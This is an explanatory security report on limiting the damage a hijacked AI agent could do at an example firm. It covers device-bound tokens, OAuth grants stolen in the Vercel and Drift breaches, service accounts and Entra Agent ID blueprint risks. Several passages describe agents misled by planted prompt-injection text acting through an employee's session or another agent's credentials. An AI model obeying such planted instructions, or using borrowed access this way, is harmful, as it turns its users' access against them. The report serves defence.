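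Their system, which Google has built into Chrome, creates a pair of keys in the laptop's security chip for each session. The private key cannot leave the chip. The website issues only short-lived cookies, and Chrome must prove it has the private key before it receives a new one. A thief who copies a cookie to another computer can use it only until it expires. Google saw "a significant reduction in session theft" in protected sessions, but Ackerman and colleagues give no figure.

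Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials* (2026) announced general availability of these credentials for Chrome on Windows in May. The protection is on by default for Google accounts and requires no action from administrators. Other websites have to add support, so an employee's sessions elsewhere may still rely on ordinary cookies.

Microsoft protects the primary refresh token in a similar way. The laptop's security chip protects a session key that signs every request made with the token, and Entra ID rejects requests without the right signature. Other refresh tokens may still work from any device, but a company can block them with a conditional access rule called Token Protection.

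This rule covers only part of what employees use. Microsoft's *Token Protection Deployment Guide* lists Outlook, Teams, OneDrive and other installed programs that connect to Microsoft's mail, file and meeting services. Microsoft says support for browser applications is still in preview and covers five administrative websites. Enforcing the preview also blocks other web applications that use the same underlying service. The rule requires a paid Entra ID licence. Microsoft notes that it protects only the user who signed in to the device, not a second account opened later.

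The rule also does not support the way certain Cloud PCs, which are hosted machines, register with Entra ID, so the deployment guide explains how to exclude them. A firm that moves agents off its laptops to protect the credentials there should check whether the agents' new machines can meet the rule. Device binding has no effect on tokens that outside applications hold on their own servers.

### What these protections do in a live session

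Credential Guard and device-bound tokens make it harder to copy a credential and use it elsewhere. They do not help against a misled agent in the clerk's live session, because the agent copies no credentials and the security chip signs its requests as usual. Microsoft says Credential Guard does not stop malware on a PC from using a credential's privileges.

The agent can also benefit from the clerk's multifactor authentication. If the clerk signed in with Windows Hello, which uses a fingerprint, face or PIN, the primary refresh token records that the clerk passed this check. Windows carries the record over to the tokens for individual applications, so neither the clerk nor the agent has to repeat it during the day.

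Companies can require users to authenticate again before particular actions, and Microsoft recommends this for sensitive ones. An agent cannot supply the clerk's fingerprint, but the clerk might supply it out of habit if the prompt appeared during a task that looked legitimate. The firm also could not ask for a fingerprint before every email.

The other defences still limit what a live session can reach. An agent without administrator rights can't read a visiting administrator's credentials, and unique local passwords stop it from using one laptop's administrator account to log in to another. Preventing credential theft also helps, even though the agent can act without stealing anything, because an intruder who can't take the credentials away has to keep working through the clerk's laptop and loses that access when the firm disconnects it.

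### Keeping powerful accounts away from laptops

Tiering separates accounts and machines by importance, so that powerful accounts never sign in to ordinary machines, where their credentials could be stolen. *Securing Sideways* (Schroder and Park, 2025) describes three tiers: Tier 0 holds domain controllers and the systems that manage them, Tier 1 holds shared servers, and Tier 2 holds laptops, phones and printers. A person who works in more than one tier has a separate account for each, with its own password and its own secret for the second sign-in check. Directory policies block each account from signing in outside its tier.

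Advocates of tiered administration argue that most serious intrusions begin on an employee's device and spread because a stolen credential works almost everywhere. If an intruder takes over a laptop, which is in Tier 2, the credentials there should work only on other Tier 2 machines. An intruder who takes over Tier 0 can still reach everything below it, because the domain controllers in Tier 0 have to manage the other tiers.

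Schroder and Park discuss four costs:

- Administrators must review every user and group for excessive permissions, and create up to two extra accounts for some people.
- Some staff may need a second computer, or a virtual machine on hardware that can support one.
- Somebody has to place each new user, device and program in the right tier.
- Old software may expect permissions that cross the tiers, so the firm has to test it and perhaps change how people work.

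They expect most employees to notice no difference. The burden falls on IT staff, who may number only two or three in a small firm.

The paper's main evidence for these benefits is a diagram of a ransomware attack on a small example network, drawn with and without tiers. In the diagram, the tiers stop the attack because the policy blocks the intruder's next sign-in, as it should if nobody has made a mistake. The paper does not measure the benefits, and it has no data on how often real tiers fail or how much they cost.

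Other research suggests that mistakes are common. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (2019) examined sign-ins on a working network and found that almost all top-tier administrators signed in to systems below their tier. They most often used systems that one group of lower-tier administrators could also access. An intruder with an account from that group could have moved up to the top tier and gained access to about 3,000 more systems.

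*Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) attributes the gradual failure of tiers to administrators' configuration errors and sign-ins that break the rules. It cites a survey in which about 70% of users had at least one path to Tier 0. That figure covers the surveyed networks in general, so it doesn't measure how much tiering helps, but it suggests that a firm should check its tiers regularly after setting them up. The case for tiering rests mostly on its strong logic and much less on measured results.

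### The help desk at Pellworth

Tiering alone would not remove the risk from Pellworth's help-desk accounts. Schroder and Park place help-desk administrators in Tier 2, and at Pellworth one such account can sign in to all 400 laptops. The tiers would keep an intruder with that account away from the servers but not from the other laptops. The same group can also reset passwords, and if it can reset server administrators' passwords, an intruder could use a reset to enter a higher tier. Microsoft's *Implementing Secure Administrative Hosts* counts help-desk accounts with such powers as privileged. Pellworth should assign laptop administration and password resets to separate groups and give the help desk no control over server and directory administrators' accounts.

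Help-desk sign-ins can also expose administrator credentials. Suppose the help desk uses the powerful directory account to sign in to five of the 400 laptops each working day, chosen roughly at random. The chance that an administrator signs in to a particular laptop within 20 working days is 1 − (1 − 5/400)^20, or about 22%, and within 60 working days it is about 53%. An intruder who controls a laptop and can wait therefore has a good chance of being present when an administrator signs in. Credential Guard would protect the administrator's hash and ticket-granting ticket, but a key logger could still record the password, and the intruder could act through the administrator's session while it was open.

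If the administrator never uses that account on a laptop, they can repair the clerk's machine by looking up its LAPS password and signing in as the local administrator. A key logger could record this password too, but it works only on the clerk's laptop, and LAPS can change it after the repair.

For repairs that require a directory account, Windows has remote connection modes that avoid passing the administrator's credentials to the laptop. According to Microsoft's *Remote Credential Guard*, these modes work only if the firm has already enabled a policy on the laptops. They also leave credentials exposed on the administrator's own computer, which Microsoft warns is a risk of remote administration in general. Microsoft advises doing such work on a dedicated machine without email, a web browser or office software. Those restrictions would also rule out most of what a desktop agent does.

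## Limiting the access tokens an agent is given

Protections on the Pellworth clerk's laptop don't cover credentials kept elsewhere. When an agent reads mail through a connector, the token that opens the mailbox is often stored on the agent supplier's servers. An intruder who breaks into those servers can use the token without touching the laptop. This has happened to users of two AI products since August 2025, and in one case a single employee's token gave an intruder access to another company's internal systems.

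### How an employee grants access

Suppose the clerk connects a new AI tool to their work account. The tool sends the clerk's browser to the identity provider, which shows a consent screen listing the permissions the tool requests. Each permission, called a scope, might cover reading mail, sending mail or opening every file. If the clerk agrees, the identity provider records the grant and issues the tool an access token and a refresh token. This takes under a minute, and in many companies nobody in IT has to approve it.

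Scopes vary widely in what they expose. Google classes nine Gmail scopes as high-risk, including those for reading mail, sending it and changing a mailbox's settings. A scope that covers only the files a user picks is not in that class. Employees seldom study the difference, and a tool may request every scope at once.

A Microsoft access token lasts one hour by default. The agent then uses a refresh token to renew it, usually without the user noticing. The same refresh token can produce access tokens for every service the user agreed to, such as mail, files and chat, so a thief who steals it can reach them all.

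Microsoft's refresh tokens last 90 days by default, or 24 hours for web applications that run entirely in the browser. For other applications, each renewal provides a new refresh token, so a tool that renews at least once every 90 days can keep its access indefinitely. The old refresh token also keeps working after a renewal, so a thief and the tool can each renew their own copy, and the supplier won't be alerted by the tool's copy failing.

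### Why a new password may not end the grant

Because the tool never had the clerk's password, changing it takes nothing away from the tool, and whether the tool's tokens survive depends on the provider's rules. Microsoft applies these to refresh tokens held by applications that run on a server and can keep a secret of their own:

| What happens | Effect on the application's refresh token |
|---|---|
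| The password expires | Keeps working |
| The employee changes or resets the password | Keeps working |
| An administrator resets it in the Azure portal | Keeps working |
| An administrator resets it in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin center | Stops working |
| The employee or an administrator revokes all the employee's refresh tokens | Stops working |

An administrator who resets the clerk's password on the wrong administrative website could easily believe that the problem was over.

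Google is stricter about mail. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, changing a password cancels both the access tokens and the refresh tokens of applications that can read the user's mail. The exceptions include programs written in Apps Script, Google's scripting system. A token that covers only files would presumably remain valid.

A second sign-in factor doesn't help much either, because the provider checks it at sign-in, not when a program presents a token. Microsoft's guidance on token theft warns that a stolen token works even if its owner passed multifactor authentication. The reliable fix is to remove the application's permission. Microsoft's *Detect and Remediate Illicit Consent Grants* states that password resets and multifactor authentication are not effective against an outside application that a user has approved. Some administrator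 resets cancel the application's tokens, as the table shows, but the grant remains, and the application can get new tokens when the user next signs in to it.

### The breach at Context.ai and Vercel

In June 2025 the AI company Context.ai released AI Office Suite, a consumer product whose agents built documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for developers, was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one of its employees signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad access to its Google Workspace, Google's business service for mail, files and calendars.

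Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) traces the intrusion to about February 2026, when malware that steals passwords and tokens infected the computer of a Context.ai employee who had reportedly downloaded cheats for the game Roblox. These details come from the security firm Hudson Rock and the news site CyberScoop. Neither Vercel's nor Context.ai's bulletin mentions the infection, and Trend Micro corrected its first timeline, so the February date is less certain than the later ones.

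In March, Context.ai discovered an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, told one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment, which ended the consumer product. It did not yet know that the intruder had probably copied users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. Shutting down the servers would not by itself have cancelled those copies, because Google decides whether a Google token works.

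The attacker used one of the tokens to take over the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account. Vercel's security bulletin (2026) reports that the attacker then got into the employee's Vercel account and, from there, one of Vercel's internal environments. There the attacker listed and decrypted customers' environment variables. These are settings that a hosted program loads when it runs, and they often include database passwords and keys to other services.

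Neither company has explained how the attacker got from the Workspace account to the Vercel account. Trend Micro suggests the attacker may have used single sign-on, credentials found in mail or files, or another connected tool. Without an explanation, it is unclear which of the employee's permissions allowed the damage.

The attacker could read only variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive". Vercel's systems could decrypt these into readable text. According to the company's notice, quoted in *Third-party AI hack triggers Vercel breach, internal environments accessed* (Paganini, 2026), Vercel stored sensitive variables in a way that prevented anyone from reading them back, and it had no evidence that the attacker had obtained any. The protection seems to have worked, but only for customers who had used it. Trend Micro notes that the setting was off by default and that developers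 had to turn it on for each variable. Vercel has since announced stronger defaults.

Vercel also checked its published software packages, which many other companies build into their products, and found no tampering. GitHub, Microsoft and two other companies helped with the check. Context.ai says its enterprise product was unaffected because it runs in customers' environments, separately from the consumer service.

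Both companies disclosed the incident on 19 April. Context.ai says it learned of the probable token theft only that day, from information Vercel supplied and its own further investigation. One Vercel customer says OpenAI had sent a warning nine days earlier about a leaked key that existed only at Vercel, but this is a single public report and doesn't show when Vercel knew of the incident. Vercel later found a few more compromised accounts and closed the incident on 16 October without publishing a total.

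The attackers breached the supplier of an AI tool, took tokens that the tool's users had granted, and used them directly, without hijacking an agent. No model had to read or obey planted text, so even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have stopped them. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspects that the attackers used AI to work faster. The evidence offered is their speed and their knowledge of Vercel's systems, both of which a skilled group with good scripts might also have shown.

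### The Salesloft Drift thefts

The thefts from Drift users in August 2025 affected many more companies. Companies use Drift, an AI chatbot, on their websites and usually connect it to their customer records in Salesforce. The sales-software company Salesloft had bought Drift the year before, The Record reported. Google's security firm Mandiant found that intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They then entered Drift's Amazon environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' systems.

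The intruders used these tokens to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems, starting by 8 August and continuing until at least 18 August. They then searched the data for passwords and keys that might open other systems. Collecting such credentials was probably their main purpose, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce.

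In its alert that day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not tell them about the token theft (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google issued a public warning on 26 August. Customers in both breaches had to wait for someone else to tell them that their tokens had been stolen.

The intruders also took tokens for a related product, Drift Email, and used them on 9 August to open a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only accounts that somebody had connected to Drift, and Larsen and colleagues state that no other account in those companies was open to them. So the limits on a delegated token work, but they don't cover what the opened account can reach. At Vercel the token also opened one person's account, and the limits did not stop that account from leading to internal systems.

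As at Context.ai, the intruders breached the supplier and had no need to mislead the chatbot.

### Requiring an administrator's approval

An approval rule would have interrupted the Vercel intrusion earlier than any other available control, when the employee tried to grant "Allow All". Somebody at Vercel would have had to decide whether to give that much access to a consumer tool from a company it had no contract with. It seems unlikely that they would have approved it.

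Microsoft has been moving its default settings in this direction. In June 2025 it announced that employees would need an administrator's consent before a third-party application could open their files and sites. Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) extended the requirement to mail, calendars and chat that autumn, and *Upcoming secure-by-default changes for Exchange APIs* (2026) added contacts and tasks this summer. Employees can still connect a few popular mail programs, such as Apple Mail and Thunderbird, without that consent, according to *Manage app consent policies*.

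These defaults apply only to companies that let Microsoft manage their consent policy, and only to new requests. Microsoft says existing grants remain unchanged, so a tool that a Pellworth employee connected in 2024 would still have its access. Pellworth would need to review the old grants separately.

Google's default is looser, allowing employees to connect any third-party application and that application to request any data the administrator has not restricted. Administrators can instead allow only basic sign-in details, or block every application they haven't reviewed, and employees can then request access. But Google handles old grants better than Microsoft. If an administrator restricts a service such as Gmail or Drive, Google revokes the tokens of applications the administrator has not trusted, and they stop working.

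Companies could also let employees approve a limited set of permissions for applications from verified publishers, as Microsoft recommends. CISA's baseline for Microsoft's cloud services, in the version quoted by the configuration-testing project Maester, is stricter and requires companies to prevent everyone except administrators from consenting to third-party applications. The stricter rule fits these two breaches better. Verification helps against impostors, but Context.ai and Salesloft were genuine companies whose servers an intruder had entered.

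Requiring approval would probably not have stopped the Drift thefts. The affected companies had connected Drift to Salesforce on purpose, and a reviewer would have seen an established supplier asking for the access its product needed. Also, if Pellworth takes two weeks to answer each request, some employees will forward work to a personal account and connect the tool there, where the firm can't monitor it.

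### Narrower scopes and shorter lives

Google's "Specific Google data" setting lets an administrator approve an application but limit the scopes it may request. For an agent that summarises supplier mail, Pellworth could allow reading messages but not sending them. If a prompt injection then misled the agent, its read-only token would not let it email the contracts to a stranger, though it might still leak them through another tool, such as a web browser.

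Narrower token scopes would have reduced what the attacker could open in the Vercel employee's account. They might also have kept the attacker out of Vercel's internal systems, but nobody has published how the attacker got from the account into those systems. If the attacker used a credential found in the employee's mail, a token without mail access would have prevented that step.

SpecterOps' *The Vercel Breach Explains Why Identity Attack Path Management Can't Wait* (2026) accepts that narrower permissions would have limited the damage but argues that they would not have solved the larger problem. Once the employee consented, the safety of Vercel's Workspace depended partly on Context.ai's servers and on what Context.ai's employees downloaded. Vercel could not have learned of this dependence from any scope setting. SpecterOps sells software for mapping such connections, so it benefits from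 this conclusion, but the reasoning seems right.

In the Drift case, narrow scopes would have helped once the intruders had the tokens. The intruders copied accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, and customers sometimes paste passwords into support cases. If the chatbot's tokens had only given access to sales contacts, the intruders would have had less to search, though some companies presumably wanted Drift to see more than that.

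Token expiry would have done little in either breach. Trend Micro dates both the theft and the first use of the Vercel employee's token to March, and the Drift thieves needed only about ten days, so a 90-day limit would not have affected either attack. Pellworth could insist on a one-day limit for some tools, but an employee whose agent works overnight would then have to reconnect it every day. An intruder still inside the supplier's servers, where device binding doesn't apply, could also take the new token.

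Expiry is more useful for grants that people have forgotten. Trend Micro advises companies to revoke any application that nobody has used for 90 days. The Vercel employee may have tried the Office Suite once and never returned. If so, this rule could have removed the grant before March, but neither bulletin gives the date of the grant or of its last legitimate use.

### Keeping a list of grants

Someone has to know a grant exists before they can narrow or remove it. Google's admin console lists the applications that have accessed company data, how many users each has, and which services each requested. New applications usually appear within 24 to 48 hours. Google's *Securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data* (2026) describes the central view that the company added in May for the settings that govern AI tools.

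Microsoft's administrative website shows the same information for only one user at a time, so Pellworth would have to open 400 pages. A script can collect all the grants in one file. Microsoft recommends that large organisations with many applications review their grants weekly. New grants can take up to a day to appear in Microsoft's audit log, so a bad grant could go unseen for about eight days with weekly reviews, rather than months or years without them.

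A reviewer at Vercel who checked the list between the employee's sign-up and March could have noticed a consumer AI tool with nearly full access to a work account. That would have stopped the intrusion before the attacker had a token to steal. But the check works only if the reviewer recognises the problem, and an unfamiliar name among a hundred others is easy to miss. Pellworth could make this easier by sorting the applications by how much they can access and starting with those that have no contract with the firm.

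A list of where they had connected Drift would have helped its customers mainly after the theft. Google first described a problem with Salesforce connections, and two days later advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A company with such a list could act on that advice within the hour. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's application so that organisations could check whether they had connected it, since the stolen tokens may have affected hundreds of users in many organisations. How quickly a revoked token stops working depends on the application.

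### Connectors that hold no stored secret

Both suppliers kept tokens for many customers in one place, so one intrusion exposed all of them. Arcade, which sells software for connecting agents to other services, identifies this as the central weakness at Context.ai. The stolen tokens still worked, so Arcade infers that they were unencrypted or that the intruder could also reach the key. Context.ai has not published those details.

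A connector can request a new credential each time it runs instead of storing a long-lived secret. The identity provider checks which program is making the request and where it is running, then issues a credential that expires after a few minutes or an hour. Any credential copied from the connector's files therefore soon stops working, but an intruder who stays inside the running system can still request new ones as the connector does.

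It suits programs that work on their own behalf better than agents that act for employees. For an agent to read the clerk's mail at night, somebody has to store proof that the clerk agreed, but the company can choose who. Cowork keeps connector tokens outside the sandbox, so Anthropic holds tokens for many customers. Running the connector in the company's own environment, as Context.ai's enterprise customers do, would keep Pellworth's tokens out of a breach at the supplier. Pellworth would then have to protect them itself, with a much smaller security staff than Anthropic's.

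In both breaches, short-lived credentials would have helped most near the end, when the Vercel attacker was reading customers' stored passwords and keys and the Drift thieves were searching Salesforce records for the same things. Trend Micro recommends that companies replace long-lived keys in their deployment systems with temporary credentials wherever the service supports it. If Vercel's customers had done so, the attacker could still have opened the variables but would have found few passwords or keys that worked for long. Vercel also warns customers that a stolen key keeps working after they delete a project, until someone replaces it at the service it opens.

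## Managing service accounts and agents' own directory identities

Many of the passwords and keys that the Vercel and Drift intruders were looking for let software sign in with nobody present. Service accounts let software do the same inside a company's own directory. At Pellworth, one service account copies every server each night, and an intruder who reached it through the purchasing clerk's hijacked agent would gain far more access than the clerk has. Companies are now creating directory accounts for AI agents too, and these have some, but not all, of the problems of service accounts.

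### Why intruders look for service accounts

Suppose the administrator who installed Pellworth's backup software in 2019 created an ordinary directory account for it, chose a password, typed it into the software and left two years later. The password hasn't changed since, because anyone who changed it would have to update every place that stores it. If they missed one, the backup would stop, and perhaps nobody would notice until the firm needed to restore a file.

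The service account has no second sign-in factor because nobody is awake at 2 a.m. to approve a prompt. It can access every server, and because its owner is unclear, nobody dares to restrict it. Each choice made sense to someone, but together they give an intruder a powerful, unmonitored account with an old password. The account signs in to every server each night, so one more sign-in would look routine.

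A backup of a domain controller contains the domain's entire directory, including password hashes, so anyone who can make one can take the credentials of everyone in the firm. The backup account therefore belongs in Tier 0 with the domain controllers, even though it isn't in any administrator group. Pellworth could use a separate account to back up the domain controllers and allow both that account and the existing one to sign in only from the backup servers.

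An intruder using the clerk's account can also exploit a weakness in Kerberos. Any user in the domain can request a service ticket for a network service, and the domain controller encrypts that ticket with a key derived from the service account's password. The intruder can test password guesses against the ticket on another computer, without causing failed sign-ins that would alert the firm. Guessing might find a password that somebody made up in 2019, but it won't find a long random one.

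### Managed service accounts

Active Directory's main remedy is the group managed service account. The domain controllers generate a long random password for it, replace the password every 30 days by default, and release it only to computers that an administrator has listed. No person chooses the password or needs to know it, so attackers can't realistically guess it and departing administrators can't take it with them.

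Before moving the backup job to such an account, Pellworth would have to check that its backup software supports one, since some older products don't. It would then have to find every server and scheduled task that uses the old account, allow only the backup servers to retrieve the new password, and test that it can still restore files. Finally, it would have to disable the old account, because keeping it as a fallback, as firms are often tempted to do, would leave the 2019 password working.

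A managed account has the same rights as the account it replaces. An intruder who controls a backup server can still read every other server, because Windows gives the backup server the account's password by design. Anyone who can add a computer to the list of those allowed to retrieve the password can do the same. A firm can forget about a managed account as easily as an ordinary one, so somebody still has to own it and review what it can reach.

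### Identities without a stored secret

In the cloud, software can often request short-lived credentials as it runs instead of storing a secret. Managed identities provide these credentials to programs on the same cloud platform, and workload identity federation extends this to programs on other companies' platforms. Microsoft recommends managed identities or certificates for agents in regular use, and recommends limiting client secrets, which are passwords for software, to development and testing.

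Client secrets, like developers' keys, tend to end up in ordinary files. At its Ignite conference in November, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview of secretless connections between some outside agent platforms and Agent 365, its service for managing agents.

An intruder who controls the running program can still use its identity, including any permissions the program doesn't need.

### The forgotten test application at Microsoft

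Excessive permissions caused most of the damage in an intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024. According to Microsoft (2024), its security team detected the attack on 12 January and identified the intruders as Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

The intruders guessed the password of an old test account that had no multifactor authentication. The account was in a test tenant, separate from the one Microsoft's staff used. (A tenant is one organisation's own instance of Entra ID.) The separation didn't keep the intruders out of Microsoft's corporate environment, because an old test application had elevated access there. They used that application to give their own applications access to corporate mailboxes.

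Closing the test account would not have removed the intruders, because an application's access can outlast the account they first used. Microsoft's investigators found the activity in the mail system's logs. They could not rely on lists of suspicious internet addresses, because the group routed its traffic through many home connections that kept changing.

A second sign-in factor would probably have stopped this entry, and Microsoft says its current policies would require one. The application's rights mattered more for containment, because without them the intruders would have had only a test account in a test tenant. Giving the application a secretless identity would not have helped much, since it would have had the same rights.

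Microsoft advises customers to check which users and applications are highly privileged, and to look most closely at any that nobody recognises or uses. It singles out applications that can act without a signed-in user, since these may have more access than they need. If an application does need to read mail, administrators can limit it to particular mailboxes. At Pellworth, the review should start with the backup account, then cover anything left over from products the firm tried and didn't buy.

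### How Microsoft Entra Agent ID works

An AI agent that works unattended is much like a service account. Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which is now generally available, gives each agent its own directory account, called an agent identity. Services across the company can recognise this cloud account, unlike the local account in the Windows agent workspace.

Many companies will have agent identities they didn't choose to create. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Studio Entra Agent ID* reports that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, creates an identity for every new agent and offers no way to opt out. Microsoft is also giving identities to agents on platforms from Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others, and expects to finish in December. Organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Microsoft's Agent 365 since May.

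A company creates its agent identities from a blueprint, a shared template for agents of one kind. The agent identities have permissions but no credentials of their own, so the agent's software uses the blueprint's credential to obtain a token for each agent. Administrators can set conditional access rules on the blueprint for all its agents. Microsoft says that disabling the blueprint prevents all of them from signing in. Some agents also get a separate user account, which lets them have a mailbox or join a Teams channel.

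Every agent must have at least one sponsor, a person or group accountable for the agent's purpose and for whether the company still needs it. An owner handles the technical side, including credentials. EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, records that a sponsor can disable an agent but needs an owner or administrator to turn it back on. This division of work seems good because a purchasing manager who sees an agent behaving oddly can stop it at once, and someone with technical knowledge has to look at it before it runs again.

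### Acting for an employee or in the agent's own name

What an agent identity does for containment depends on whose access the agent uses.

| How the agent acts | Whose access it uses | Which conditional access rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| For a signed-in employee | The employee's, within the permissions the agent has | The employee's |
| In its own name | Its own | Rules for agents |
| Through its own user account | That account's | Rules for agents |

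With delegated permissions, an agent that reads mail for a clerk can open only what the clerk can open, and only if the firm has also given the agent permission to read mail. An agent that sorts every supplier's invoices overnight runs without a signed-in employee, so it needs its own permissions, which might cover every mailbox in the firm. Microsoft advises against giving an agent its own permissions where delegated ones would do.

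Most desktop agents act for an employee. According to EntraDiff's record of the documentation, Entra ID applies the employee's rules to these agents' traffic, so a rule aimed at agent identities does not cover it. Pellworth would be wrong to assume that a rule blocking risky agents covered the clerk's desktop agent.

Rules for agents also can't require a fingerprint or a code, so they rely on which agent is signing in, where it is connecting from, and whether Microsoft considers it risky. In July, Datadog Security Labs found a notice in Microsoft's documentation that all of the company's risk detections for agents were offline. In November, Microsoft announced a preview of a continuously updated risk rating for agents.

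Giving a desktop agent its own identity should still make it easier to trace and stop. Microsoft says its new controls for agents on employees' computers can restrict a risky agent while the employee keeps working. Tracing an agent takes some effort. Programs reach mail, files and the directory through Microsoft Graph, and Microsoft says Graph's activity logs record agent identities as applications and agents' user accounts as users. Pellworth's investigator would have to match those entries with the sign-in logs to find out which came from an agent.

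### What control of a blueprint gives an intruder

Researchers began publishing tests of Entra Agent ID in 2026, and most of their concerns involve the blueprint from which agents are created. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026), anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can act as every agent created from it. A blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant, and a software supplier's blueprint may serve many customers' tenants.

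If Pellworth gave each of its 400 desktop agents an identity, it would need at least two blueprints because of the limit of 250 per blueprint. If the agents were split evenly between two blueprints, one stolen credential would expose 200 of them. Using eight blueprints would reduce that to 50, but the firm would have eight credentials to protect. Grouping the agents by what they can access is probably more useful than making the groups equal, since it keeps the finance department's agents separate from those that book meeting rooms.

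The damage also depends on which permissions the agents can have. Microsoft blocks the most powerful ones, including the Global Administrator role, which controls a whole tenant. In June, the security firm Compass Security (2026) tried to assign 1,041 permissions to agent identities, and Microsoft's system allowed 944. Most of these were not especially dangerous, but the firm classed six as serious enough to put the whole tenant at risk. Some had much the same effect as permissions that Microsoft blocked.

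Compass Security also tested who could change blueprints and agents, and only 60 of about 460 attempts succeeded. Blueprint owners and two administrator roles could make every change the researcher tried on a blueprint. Sponsors could do almost nothing except add other sponsors. The research took about two weeks. It left out conditional access, so a company with strict access rules might be better protected than these results suggest.

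As with Context.ai's stored tokens, the customer can't see or replace the credential for a supplier's blueprint, because the supplier manages it. Datadog Security Labs demonstrated that an intruder who controlled a supplier's blueprint could fully compromise a customer's tenant if the agents there had high-risk permissions. It therefore treats giving permissions to such an agent as equivalent to giving them to the supplier. It recommends creating the blueprint in the customer's own tenant where possible, replacing client secrets, and restricting who can manage blueprints. A customer can also check its sign-in logs for supplier blueprints that use client secrets, though the logs show only secrets that someone has already used.

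### Microsoft's fixes and a looser default

Microsoft has fixed the most serious flaw that researchers reported. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* found that a role for managing agents also let its holders take control of ordinary applications unrelated to agents. Microsoft had built agent identities on service principals, the accounts that applications have in a tenant, and the role's permissions mistakenly extended to the older application accounts. Silverfort reported the flaw on 1 March, and Microsoft finished the fix on 9 April.

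Few organisations were using the role by then, which limited the practical risk. But about 99% of the tenants Silverfort examined had at least one privileged service principal that someone with the role might have taken over. Just over half of the tenants had agent identities, and almost half of those tenants had more than 100. Silverfort sells identity security and drew these figures from its customers, so they may not describe companies in general.

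Compass Security found that a blueprint could always create more agent identities in a tenant, even if the administrator could see no permission for it. Nair (2026), in *Microsoft Entra Agent ID Blueprint Registration To Prevent Unauthorized Agent Creation*, reports that Microsoft has also ended this automatic permission. Administrators have had to grant it explicitly since enforcement began on 4 November, and agents that relied on the old behaviour may fail.

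On the same day, Microsoft loosened a different setting so that ordinary users can create blueprints unless an administrator turns this off, as Topedia Blog's *Control who can create agent blueprints in Microsoft Entra* (2026) also explains. A new blueprint gives an intruder little by itself, because administrators still have to approve any powerful permissions.

The danger is more likely to come later, when an agent is given much wider access than its creator has. Suppose the Pellworth clerk builds a useful agent, and an administrator gives it access to every supplier file. If the clerk still owns the blueprint, anyone who takes over the clerk's account could control that agent. Pellworth should turn the setting off, or at least move a blueprint to an owner whose account is well protected before giving its agents wide permissions.

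### Agents that use their maker's access

An intruder may not need to control an agent's blueprint or credential if the agent will carry out the intruder's requests. Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, describes agents built in Copilot Studio that connect to other systems with their maker's credentials. Anyone allowed to use such an agent can use the maker's access through it, whatever their own permissions.

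For example, a finance analyst at Pellworth builds an agent that answers questions about unpaid invoices, connects it to the accounting system with the analyst's own sign-in, and shares it with the whole firm. The purchasing clerk can't open the accounting system but can ask the invoice agent about what's in it. An outsider who has hijacked the clerk's desktop agent can do the same without stealing any credentials, and the accounting system's records would show the analyst as the user. How much the outsider could learn or change depends on what the invoice agent's tools allow.

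Some agents don't require users to sign in, so anyone with the link can use them. A public agent that only answers questions about opening hours is harmless, but one that also has its maker's access to company files lets strangers use that access. Colleagues with permission to edit an agent are another risk, because they may be able to change its instructions while it keeps using the maker's credentials.

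Each setting can look reasonable to the person who reviews it, because the analyst needs the accounts and the firm wants its staff to use the agent. Shamir works for SpecterOps, which sells the software the article introduces for finding such combinations. The article explains how these combinations arise but doesn't measure how common they are. Microsoft's documentation confirms the underlying behaviour.

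Shamir reports that Microsoft has added controls that let administrators restrict both maker-provided credentials and anonymous access. Where the job allows it, it is better for the agent to use the access of whoever is asking. The clerk's question about the accounts would then fail, as it should. If everyone at Pellworth needs to know which invoices are unpaid, the firm could give the agent an identity that can read only that list.

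### Whether separate identities are worth having

People who favour separate agent identities mostly argue that they make it easier to trace an agent's actions and revoke its access. Critics can reply that every identity is one more account for somebody to misconfigure or forget. Much of the evidence for this objection comes from Microsoft, which warns that agents often accumulate broad permissions, that some no longer have an owner or sponsor, and that dormant agents can keep their access long after they are needed. Microsoft (2026) also expects companies that manage employees' access badly to have the same trouble with agents.

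Suppose Pellworth adds an AI agent that reads the nightly backup reports and reruns any job that failed. Letting the agent use the existing backup account would be easiest, but the logs would then show the same account for the agent and the backup software. If a planted message misled the agent, disabling the account to stop it would also stop the backups, perhaps in the middle of an attack, when the firm needed them most.

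If the agent had its own identity, its actions would appear separately in the logs, and the firm could disable it without stopping the backups. It would also need much less access, because it can read reports and restart jobs without seeing the contents of any server. A hijacked agent could therefore cause some nuisance but could not copy the domain controllers' records.

That benefit disappears if a busy administrator copies the backup account's permissions to the new identity to make sure it works. Pellworth would then have two accounts that can read everything, and an intruder would need only one. This is the critics' best point, but it is more an objection to careless permissions than to separate identities. The shared account would have had the same excessive access, and no one could have told who was using it.

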